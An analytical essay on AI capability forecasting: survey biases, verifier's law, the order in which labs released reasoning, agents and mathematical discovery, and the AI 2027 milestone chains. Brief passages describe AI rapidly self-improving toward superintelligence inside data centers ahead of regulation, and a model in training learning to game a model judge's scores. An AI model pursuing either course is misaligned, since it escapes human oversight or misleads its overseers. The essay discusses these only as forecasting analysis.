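Half of the survey's respondents gave the year by which a task would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that the task would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both methods should express the same belief, but the fixed periods consistently produced later dates.

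The effect was large for the question of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named a year put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same inconsistency in the raw answers. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, but others asked how likely the same thing was within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

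Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but didn't give a 50% chance that AI would be able to take over all occupations until 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close. Adamczewski argues for combining the two questions, which gives 2073.

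This effect probably changed the dates much more than the order. Grace and colleagues used both question formats for every task and weighted them equally, so a format that produces later answers would push back the dates for most tasks. The effect also can't explain the large error about mathematics. If the 27-year forecast for a long-standing problem shrank in the same proportion as the forecast for all tasks did under the format that produces earlier answers, it would fall to about 19 years. The forecast date would then be 2042, still 16 years after the event.

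The task descriptions could affect the order. Several tasks added in 2023 specify that the AI must work without further human help, and the theorem-proving task includes choosing which theorems to prove. A respondent who considered only the proof would have answered a different question from one who considered the whole task.

### How accurate earlier and later forecasts were

The record of earlier forecasts gave little reason to expect such a large error. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reported a similar survey from 2016, in which researchers expected AI to write high school essays by 2026 and a bestselling book by 2049. Asterisk reported that by 2023, six of the milestones had come earlier than predicted and six later, mostly by small margins. Language tasks had already begun to arrive early, with chatbots writing competent essays three years before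 the predicted date.

Researchers revised their expectations unevenly after ChatGPT. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. According to AI Impacts, which runs the survey, the date for a bestselling novel moved to about 2030, and the date for automating AI researchers moved about 25 years earlier. The forecast for publishable theorems hardly moved, although mathematics went on to produce one of the biggest surprises of 2026. Respondents who named a year for that task gave nearly the same answer in both surveys.

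A later panel also underestimated progress, this time in programming. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

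## Why capabilities came in this order

Forecasters underestimated AI most clearly in mathematics and programming. AI companies worked especially hard on both, and in both a program can check the results. Either fact could explain why those abilities came early. Laboratories with different priorities should have reached the levels in different orders if the companies' choices determined the order, and in similar orders if the technology did.

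### What each company worked on

Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI spent years on the research that led to o1, and that its leaders kept investing even though much of the work failed. Brown had studied poker programs and saw AlphaGo as a precedent for giving a model more time to think. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move, and it was noticeably worse than the best human players when it had to move instantly. But its search method suited Go and not poker, so OpenAI needed a way to use extra thinking time that worked in many fields.

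After AlphaGo, DeepMind kept combining a system that proposes solutions with a program that scores them, as in AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. This approach probably explains why DeepMind reported mathematical discoveries before it had a reasoning model.

Anthropic concentrated on code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, described the plan in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026). The company would first develop strong coding abilities, because sophisticated tool use depends on them, and try its products on technical customers before offering them to everyone else. In January 2026 it released Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program. Cherny's team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

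This plan may look clearer in hindsight than it was. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as expected over the previous three years, but he doubted that he would have predicted "the specific direction of code" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

Coding then helped Anthropic earn a great deal of money. Amodei said that the company's revenue had grown tenfold a year, reaching about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. By the end of October 2026, it was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These figures cover the whole company, so coding's share is unclear, but most of the revenue came after Anthropic had taken the technical lead. When the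 upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on software tasks in October 2024, revenue was around a hundredth of what it would be two years later. The hope of revenue may have guided the early work, but the revenue itself mainly gave Anthropic a reason to continue.

In March 2026, OpenAI narrowed its focus to coding tools and business customers in response to Claude Code and Cowork (The Decoder). Its executives called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call" (Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*). The executives had reviewed the company's projects and chosen Codex because businesses would pay for it (DT Next's *High-wire act*). OpenAI also began winding down its video app, Sora, and its Atlas browser. Altman admitted to TIME that the company had made "missteps" in its products and had fallen behind in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text (eWeek's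 *OpenAI’s Reset*).

### Did the ladder set the path?

The lower rungs of OpenAI's ladder mostly described work already under way. The company had been developing its ideas about reasoning since 2021, three years before it showed employees the five levels. The ladder therefore can't be the reason OpenAI worked on reasoning before it sold agents.

Planning for a capability early can do little if the technology isn't ready. OpenAI planned for computer use before it began serious work on reasoning, yet its reasoning model came out first. Bob McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI was already working on computer use before several employees left to found Anthropic. One person from the project went to Anthropic, and another developed Operator at OpenAI. The two companies released their versions three months apart. McGrew attributes the long wait to the years it took for models to become good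 enough with images.

The upper rungs are closer to goals. At a 2025 OpenAI event with Mark Chen, the company's head of research, mathematical research was described as having "always been the goal", with contest medals only a step toward it. OpenAI later also set targets for an automated research intern and an automated researcher.

The ladder doesn't seem to have guided spending very closely, though. A video app and a browser don't fit well on any of its rungs, and a competitor's success prompted the return to coding. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman was describing the industry as entering a third stage, after chatbots and coding agents. That sequence has no separate stage for reasoning.

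### Verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the best-known technical explanation. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Wei's "verifier's law", proposed in 2025, is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

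Wei gives five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to software and to running a shop, one of the abilities AI still lacks.

| Condition | Software with good tests | Running a shop |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Mostly | On profit, but less on fair treatment of customers |
| Checking takes seconds | Often | No, results take weeks |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Only in a simulation |
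| The check closely tracks quality | Fairly closely | No, luck and the season also affect profit |
| Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Yes, by profit |

The speed and scale of grading matter because reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Suppose a company wants to grade a million attempts. If each check takes 10 seconds and 1,000 computers work in parallel, grading takes less than three hours. If an expert needs half an hour per attempt, 100 experts would need 5,000 hours each, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

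A checker's accuracy matters most on hard problems, because most attempts at them are wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct solutions and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the rewarded attempts are right. If the model solved the problem half the time, 95% of the rewarded attempts would be right. Random errors mainly slow learning, but if most of the wrong solutions the checker accepts use the same shortcut, training will teach the model that shortcut. A checker like Lean, which almost never accepts a false proof, is therefore especially valuable at the frontier of mathematics.

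The law also helps explain why some discoveries came before dependable agents. Wei describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A discovery system needs to solve such a problem only once, so it can succeed even if it does well only on the problem it practiced. In ordinary machine learning that would count as failure, and an agent with the same limitation would be useless on its next task.

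Sholto Douglas of Anthropic gave a similar explanation in May 2025, telling Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that software had advanced fastest partly because it is so easy to verify. He thought AI was more likely to do Nobel-worthy work than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more layers that can be checked. He also expected that within about a year, agents could do close to a day of a junior engineer's work. This forecast was about right, since METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026.

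### Where the law fails

Conversation is the clearest exception. By 2023, before models were good at competition mathematics, chatbots could write tactful replies and interesting essays tolerably well, though no program can compute whether writing is tactful or interesting. They learned from a huge amount of human writing, and then from people's judgments of which of two answers was better. Plentiful examples can therefore make a task easy to train for even when the results are hard to check.

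Computer use came later than Wei's conditions would suggest. OSWorld's tasks meet most of the conditions, since a script can check results such as whether an agent duplicated the right slides, but agents were far worse at these tasks than at repairing software. The conditions leave out the cost of building practice environments and the difficulty of reading a screen. Douglas had expected computer use to be somewhat better by May 2025 than it was, so the lag was not simply a choice to work on something else.

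Ease of checking doesn't fully explain progress on famous open problems either. It made mathematics good for training, but a model learns from a reward only if it sometimes earns one, so it couldn't learn by repeatedly failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It has to learn on easier problems, and the largest results also depended on how well that training generalized to harder ones.

The prediction that AI will solve everything solvable and easy to check is hard to refute, because a defender can say that any remaining problem is unsolvable or that companies have not tried hard enough. Comparing tasks gives a more useful prediction because it can be wrong, as it was for conversation.

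### Moravec's paradox

An older explanation comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out in the 1980s that computers were good at checkers and intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a small child. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult, but it may need less computation.

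OpenAI's early history fits this well. Ilge Akkaya, who later worked on o1, joined the company's robotics team because robots then looked like the way to AGI. The team spent years teaching a robot to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Before joining OpenAI, McGrew built a robot that played checkers using a camera, and in 2016 he concluded that it was far from being a product. Programs had been beating the best human checkers players since the 1990s, so the difficult part was seeing the board and moving the pieces.

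The paradox also explains why leading models were still getting some simple questions about pictures wrong in November 2026. Verifier's law does not explain these errors, because the answers are easy to check.

Moravec's explanation has exceptions of its own, however. Conversation is effortless for people and came first. GPT-6 Astra was better than people at judging distances in pictures, another skill people use without thinking. Deciding which research questions are worth asking is hard for people and has come late for AI. Both easy and hard tasks for people can therefore come early or late for AI, and people tend to remember only the surprising cases. Moravec's explanation also doesn't distinguish proving a theorem from choosing a good one, since both skills are abstract and recent in human evolution. Verifier's law does distinguish them, because only the proof can be checked reliably.

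### Four laboratories compared

The next table lists early public releases from three American laboratories and DeepSeek. The agent column includes systems that operate a computer or work through software tasks. Google's chatbot came from the wider company, shortly before it formed Google DeepMind.

| Laboratory | Chatbot | Reasoning model | Agent | New mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2022, ChatGPT | September 2024, o1-preview | January 2025, Operator | Early 2026, minor Erdős problems |
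| Anthropic | March 2023, Claude | February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024, computer use | July 2026, Jacobian counterexample |
| Google DeepMind | March 2023, Bard | December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024, Project Mariner, for testers | December 2023, FunSearch |
| DeepSeek | November 2023, DeepSeek Chat | January 2025, R1 | August 2025, V3.1 | No well-known result |

OpenAI had a false start in mathematics before the date it gives for that capability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that internal models had "solved" ten open problems mostly by finding existing solutions in the literature. The models later produced more than ten new solutions that he considered worth publishing.

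The order differed between laboratories. OpenAI and DeepSeek released a reasoning model before an agent, and Anthropic did the reverse. Google DeepMind produced new mathematics first, then released a reasoning model and an agent in the same month. Each difference matches the company's known priorities, as the first explanation predicts.

The gap in timing between reasoning and agency was small. All four laboratories had a reasoning model within five months of o1-preview, and the three American ones had an agent within three months of Anthropic's. At OpenAI and Anthropic, general-purpose models produced new mathematics at least a year after both. Companies' priorities seem to have shifted releases by months, while mathematical discovery took longer wherever a company relied on a general model. FunSearch avoided that wait by using a human-written evaluator and a model specialized for code.

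Release dates are an imperfect measure of when capabilities arrive, since a company may hold back a finished system or sell an unfinished one. DeepSeek's earlier models could already call tools, so V3.1 is better described as its first major release aimed at agents.

### How much was imitation?

The laboratories did not work independently, so their close dates are weaker evidence that the technology determined the order. McGrew said that OpenAI worked on reasoning for years and that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic then took it up within a few months. Once o1 had shown that the approach worked, other companies could skip many of the failed experiments. OpenAI's turn toward coding in 2026 was also imitation, as its executives openly acknowledged. The four laboratories' similar progress may therefore be closer to one or two independent observations than to four.

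Imitation explains why companies attempt the same thing, but not why one attempt succeeds quickly and another takes years. Comparing effort with results is a better test. OpenAI worked on robotics for years without producing a general-purpose robot. In 2025, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after a core team of three made a final push lasting a couple of months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

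This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the three relied on the company's much larger work on training models, and other OpenAI researchers had spent years on mathematics. The robotics team had no such models to build on. Even so, the effort aimed directly at each goal poorly predicted which one OpenAI would reach first. This result and the long wait for computer use suggest that the order depended on the technology when abilities were far apart in difficulty, and on companies' choices when they were close.

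### When investment moves

The two explanations also overlap, because companies can pay to make work easier to check. Wei notes that researchers can do this in advance, for example by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes how, by late 2025, companies were selling AI laboratories practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Laboratories also outsourced much of the work of copying websites for computer-use agents to practice on, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Douglas described the choice as spending more on computing or paying people for more detailed feedback. A model that can practice a million times cheaply can learn from a rare success, but it needs more guidance when each attempt is expensive.

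Software already had tests, and more of the work is written down than in most other jobs. Patel argued to Amodei that a codebase works as a ready-made memory because it holds much of what a new employee would need months to learn.

Success in coding then made it easier for AI to take on other work. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that "very little" in the Codex agent is specific to coding. Coding agents can also help build new products and practice environments. Early investment in code may therefore have widened coding's lead over other skills at first and later helped them catch up.

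The order seen so far may not continue once companies shift their investment to other capabilities. In August 2026, Altman said that OpenAI had given up good products to concentrate its computing power and staff on general knowledge work, scientific discovery and infrastructure (Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026)). If companies can make office work easy to practice and check, agents could improve faster at it than at software, where the easiest gains may already have been made. Progress at running a real shop would be harder to speed up, because the results still take weeks to arrive.

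### Training on work that is hard to check

Companies have several ways to train models without an exact checker, but each has a known weakness. People can compare pairs of answers, as they did for the first chatbots, but Douglas pointed out that people tend to prefer longer answers. An expert can write a checklist for each task, but this takes time. Another model can act as the judge, which is cheap, but the model in training may learn to produce answers that get high scores instead of good answers.

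Yegon Kim suggests that an agent could also create its own checks for parts of a problem. A research plan has no correct answer, for example, but an agent can test whether its code runs and whether its statistics add up. These checks still miss whatever nobody thought to test. Alperen Keles doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system, because each has a different idea of what the system should do.

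The alternative is to train on checkable tasks and hope the skill carries over to uncheckable ones. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and was now adding many other tasks. He compared this with the step from GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, to GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web. GPT-1 had generalized poorly, and GPT-2 did much better. He said Anthropic already saw substantial transfer from checkable to uncheckable work. He still had a small doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel.

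Patel drew the opposite conclusion from the same spending. He argued that if models were close to learning as people do, laboratories would not need to buy separate practice tasks for browsers and spreadsheets. Amodei replied that the aim was to provide enough variety for models to generalize, not to cover every skill. The purchases are consistent with both views. Testing models on jobs for which no company has built practice tasks would distinguish between them.

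There is little public evidence on that question. Amodei gave no figures for the transfer he described. The small Qwen model that learned to use code on mathematics problems also improved in business and philosophy, but the experiment tested it on questions with known answers. METR found that within a year models had become better at designing evaluations, a task closer to the kind of judgment in dispute. That improvement could have come from transfer, from training on work graded by people or other models, or from general improvement in the models. The companies have not published enough about their training to tell which.

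## Forecasts that depend on the order

Adding up the estimated time for each level of a ladder gives the right date only if work on each level starts when the level below is finished. AI companies worked on reasoning, agents and discovery at the same time, so the sum gives a date that is too late. Assuming the order can also make a forecast too early. Someone who thinks discovery requires agency will take the first AI discovery as a sign that dependable agents are close.

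### Stages in sequence and in parallel

Suppose three capabilities take an average of 12, 18 and 24 months to develop. If work on each can start only when the one before it is finished, the last arrives after 54 months on average. If work on all three starts together, the total time is however long the slowest takes.

This takes longer than 24 months on average, because the capability with the longest average isn't always the slowest. Suppose the three lengths are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that an unfinished stage is equally likely to finish in any given month, however long it has already taken. The first of two such stages to finish takes 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*) months on average, where *a* and *b* are their means. The average for the last of three is the sum of the means, minus the average for the first of each pair, plus the average for the first of all three:

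(12 + 18 + 24) − (7.2 + 8.0 + 10.3) + 5.5 ≈ 34 months

The chance of having all three within two years is 40% in parallel and only 16% in sequence.

Parallel work also makes the order unreliable. The averages here follow the ladder's order, which is also the most likely order, but the stages finish in that order only 26% of the time. A forecaster should therefore expect a few reversals, even after estimating every average correctly.

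Real stages are not independent, and the average depends on how they are connected:

| Assumption | Average time until the last capability |
|---|---|
| Each stage waits for the one before | 54 months |
| All start together, with independent lengths | 34 months |
| All start together, with perfectly correlated lengths | 24 months |
| All start together, but one team has to do all the work | 54 months |

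Stage lengths are correlated if something like a better general model speeds up every stage. If the correlation is perfect, the 24-month stage is always the slowest, so the average time to finish all the stages in parallel falls to 24 months. When the stages run in sequence, the average total stays the same but becomes much less certain, with the standard deviation rising from 32 months to 54.

A shared bottleneck has the opposite effect, because starting the stages together only spreads the same researchers or computing power more thinly. AI development has some correlation between stages and some competition for resources. Models differ mostly in general capability, which suggests correlation, but OpenAI gave up products in 2026 to free computing power and staff for other work.

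Adding the times can still give the right answer if each one counts only the wait remaining after the earlier capabilities arrive, instead of the full length of the work. In the parallel example, the first capability takes 12 months. The second takes another 10.8 months on average, counting zero for the 40% of cases in which it is already finished. The third takes another 11.3 months after both are finished. These add up to about 34 months, so the mistake in a ladder forecast is counting overlapping work twice.

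### What a discovery implies about agents

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that dependable general agents will arrive within a year, and then learns that an AI system has made a mathematical discovery. If discovery usually requires agency, this news might be four times as likely if such agents will arrive within a year as if they won't. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by four, from 2:3 to 8:3, which raises the probability to 73%.

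Now suppose the discovery came from a search in which a program scored every attempt. Such a search might produce a discovery with probability 0.8 if agents are near and 0.7 if they are not. The updated probability is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 43%

The same news now provides almost no evidence about agents. The lack of a discovery is equally easy to misread. If the four-to-one ratio came from probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a year without a discovery would lower the forecast from 40% to 14%. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the forecast would fall only to 31%.

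FunSearch is the clearest real case. Someone who trusted the ladder could have concluded from FunSearch's December 2023 cap set that dependable agents were close, but METR's 50% time horizon didn't reach a working day until February 2026. The 2026 proofs are better evidence that models can persist at a task, but still weak evidence that they are dependable.

### Altman's dates for agents, insights and robots

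In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote in June 2025 that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived that year. He wrote that systems able to work out novel insights would "likely" follow in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" follow in 2027.

The first two dates have held up well on a loose reading. Coding agents became useful in 2025, and general models solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026. On other readings, the first date was too early, because agents still could not do several days of work with 80% reliability in December 2026, and the second was too late, because AlphaEvolve had produced new mathematics a month before Altman's essay appeared. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called the sequence a bold prediction but had reservations about the word "may" and about what Altman's terms covered. The robot prediction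 isn't due yet, and it will need a precise definition, since factory robots have done real-world tasks for decades.

Altman did not say that any of the three capabilities required the one before, so a delay to one need not affect the others. A forecaster who assumed that each did would have seen how unreliable agents still were at the end of 2025 and postponed the second capability, novel insights, to 2027 or later. Altman's original prediction for it turned out to be right. There is also little reason to expect that a model that proves theorems will soon be able to handle objects.

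### The two chains in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published a much more detailed forecast, *AI 2027*. In its scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company, then the rest of AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Two chains of milestones support the story. The first ends at a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding of a company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. They then listed what such an AI would still lack. The table gives their median estimates, and those of the forecasting company FutureSearch, of how many months each gap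 would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

| What the AI must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| AI companies' own specialized work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
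| Working far faster and more cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The totals are only a guide. Most of the estimates have long upper tails, so the median of the sum is higher than the sum of the medians. The simulation also shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up research.

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that the gaps between milestones "must be crossed sequentially". This is true by definition, because each milestone repeats the previous one and adds a requirement. Work on a later gap can still start before an earlier one closes, and their estimates partly allow for this overlap. Lifland, for example, assumed that an AI able to complete very large coding projects would already be 50% to 90% of the way to coping with poor feedback. The estimates therefore mostly cover the time left after the previous gap closes, so adding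 them is reasonable. But the model gives every gap a positive length, so it can't represent a case in which AI already has a later ability when it acquires an earlier one.

The forecasters disagreed because they estimated different sizes for the gaps. FutureSearch's *superhuman coding in ai 2027 not so fast* endorses the same method, but its median forecast is January 2032 from the model alone and November 2033 after other considerations. The row about vague goals explains much of the difference from Lifland. FutureSearch now looks more accurate there, since the best models of late 2026 still did much worse on work that needs judgment than on tasks with automatic tests.

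The second chain begins with the superhuman coder, which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume arrives in March 2027.

| Milestone | Median date | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Speed-up of algorithmic progress from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
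| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

The human-only times add up to 118 years, and the forecast compresses them into 13 months. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the last column, which Kokotajlo and Lifland based largely on judgment and on surveys of AI researchers.

This chain allows for a skipped rung, because the coder and the researcher can arrive together. The researcher can't arrive first, since coding is part of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a joint arrival a 15% chance, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be harder for AI. They gave the other 85% to coding coming first, because it has more training data and is easier to check. Events so far have fit that expectation. By late 2026, agents were running experiments at AI companies, but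 people still chose most of the experiments.

### What the forecasters changed

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to 75%. Only some of the predictions fell behind. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of 85%, and the speed-up of AI research was also behind. If progress in each area had strictly depended on progress in the one before it, revenue would probably have fallen behind too.

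The largest corrections had little to do with the order of the stages. In May 2025, Lifland's median from the gap model moved from December 2028 to March 2030, mainly because the revised model better accounted for research getting harder as the easy improvements run out. The forecasters later found a bug that had made the median about nine months too early by exaggerating how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived.

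In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the list of gaps. It still has three stages: AI automates coding, then acquires research taste (the judgment to choose experiments and learn from them), and then improves itself without human researchers. But it accounts for overlap by using the same equations throughout and having research taste improve while AI is still learning to code. The better an AI's taste is when it finishes automating coding, the shorter the second stage. The model also accounts for correlation by assuming that an AI that improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at taste.

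With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the closest version of the old model. A smaller research speed-up before the milestone accounted for about two of those years. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about one year, the need for computing power to run experiments added about another, and other revised estimates added the rest.

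The dates then moved earlier again. The project's headline milestone was now an automated coder, which exists once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

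The August update added two methods that need no list of gaps, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest form of the coding method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled coders' speed, and that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months. An automated coder would require a 20-fold speed-up. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in May 2028. In the full model, METR's time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder.

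The November update was a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in February the research speed-up had been among the scenario's predictions that were running behind schedule.

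All the forecasters on the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. A superhuman researcher has to be able to code, so Lifland's date for automated coding must have moved about two years earlier in three months. The METR report was the largest single reason for the change, and its estimate of the acceleration was very uncertain, so the new forecast should have wide error bars.

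### Why some order is causal

The defense of these chains is that progress in AI research, unlike progress in other abilities, speeds up progress in the rest. For example, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take four years with human researchers alone, but about 10 months if research went five times as fast, and two months at 25 times. The coder isn't strictly necessary, since people could build the researcher without it, but removing it would delay everything after it, which makes the order causal.

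Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes how small boosts to research could compound into superintelligence in about a year. This could happen inside data centers before regulation or the time needed to build factories slowed it down, and companies might not release good consumer products along the way. This order is quite different from that of OpenAI's ladder, because AI could become superhuman at research before agents were widely used or could run a shop.

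In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that is better than people at nearly everything, but puts the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

The link from AI research to other abilities is the weakest part of the chain. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR measured progress toward automating AI research and has no evidence about whether that automation would lead to other abilities. People who expect a long wait usually think AI will lack data from other kinds of work, which faster AI research may not supply.

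This objection is persuasive for skills that AI can practice only in the real world. Suppose that learning to run a shop takes 12 months of research and 12 months of waiting for sales results. Doing the research ten times as fast would cut the total from 24 months to about 13, and no research speedup could bring it below 12. Better simulations might shorten the wait, but someone would still have to check them against real customers.

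Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt to estimate that if Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as the old trend implies, that alone could have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

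A survey at OpenAI also suggests that AI has a smaller effect on researchers' work than Anthropic's staff reported. The median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast as they would with GPT-5.2. The speed-up compared with having no AI should be larger. Because the survey comes from a different company, it weakens the case for a very large speed-up at Anthropic but doesn't refute it.

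Forecasters can ask about the causal link directly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) described a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. One question was how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on several research tasks by 2027. This separates what forecasters think the first milestone would cause from whether they expect it to happen.

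A full forecast also has to count the other ways of reaching the outcome. Suppose the first milestone has a 50% chance of happening, and a large acceleration has a 40% chance if the milestone happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Multiplying along the chain gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, but the total chance of a large acceleration is 25%, because there is also a 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% chance that it happens without the first milestone.

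### Forecasts based on breadth

Other forecasts estimate when AI will be able to do everything on a list, regardless of the order in which it gains those abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a spring 2026 panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

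These dates don't depend on which occupation comes first, because the milestone arrives with the last one. They do depend on how many occupations are on the list. Suppose there are 100, each taking two years on average, with independent and exponentially distributed times. The last one then takes

24 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 124 months

That is more than ten years, even though AI masters the average occupation in two. Correlation would shorten the wait, but the example shows how someone can expect very fast progress in most jobs and still give a late date for all of them. This may explain part of the large gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. Much of the rest probably comes from disagreement about whether faster AI research would quickly lead to AI mastering the slowest occupations too.

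The panel also seems to have underestimated progress on the narrower question of software tasks. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. For the end of 2026, they predicted 80% time horizons of 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. If GPT-5's ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of roughly 7 hours, twice what the panel expected. The panel's late date for all occupations may therefore reflect some general caution as well as the difficulty of the last few occupations.

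### Which forecasts survive a reordering

Trend extrapolation follows one quantity and doesn't need a ladder of capabilities. Its errors come from changes in the trend. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for METR's time horizons was too low, even though it allowed for growth somewhat faster than the long-run trend. The year before, Greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for a jump to 8 hours by August 2025, which didn't happen. Neither forecast depended on the order in which AI acquired other abilities.

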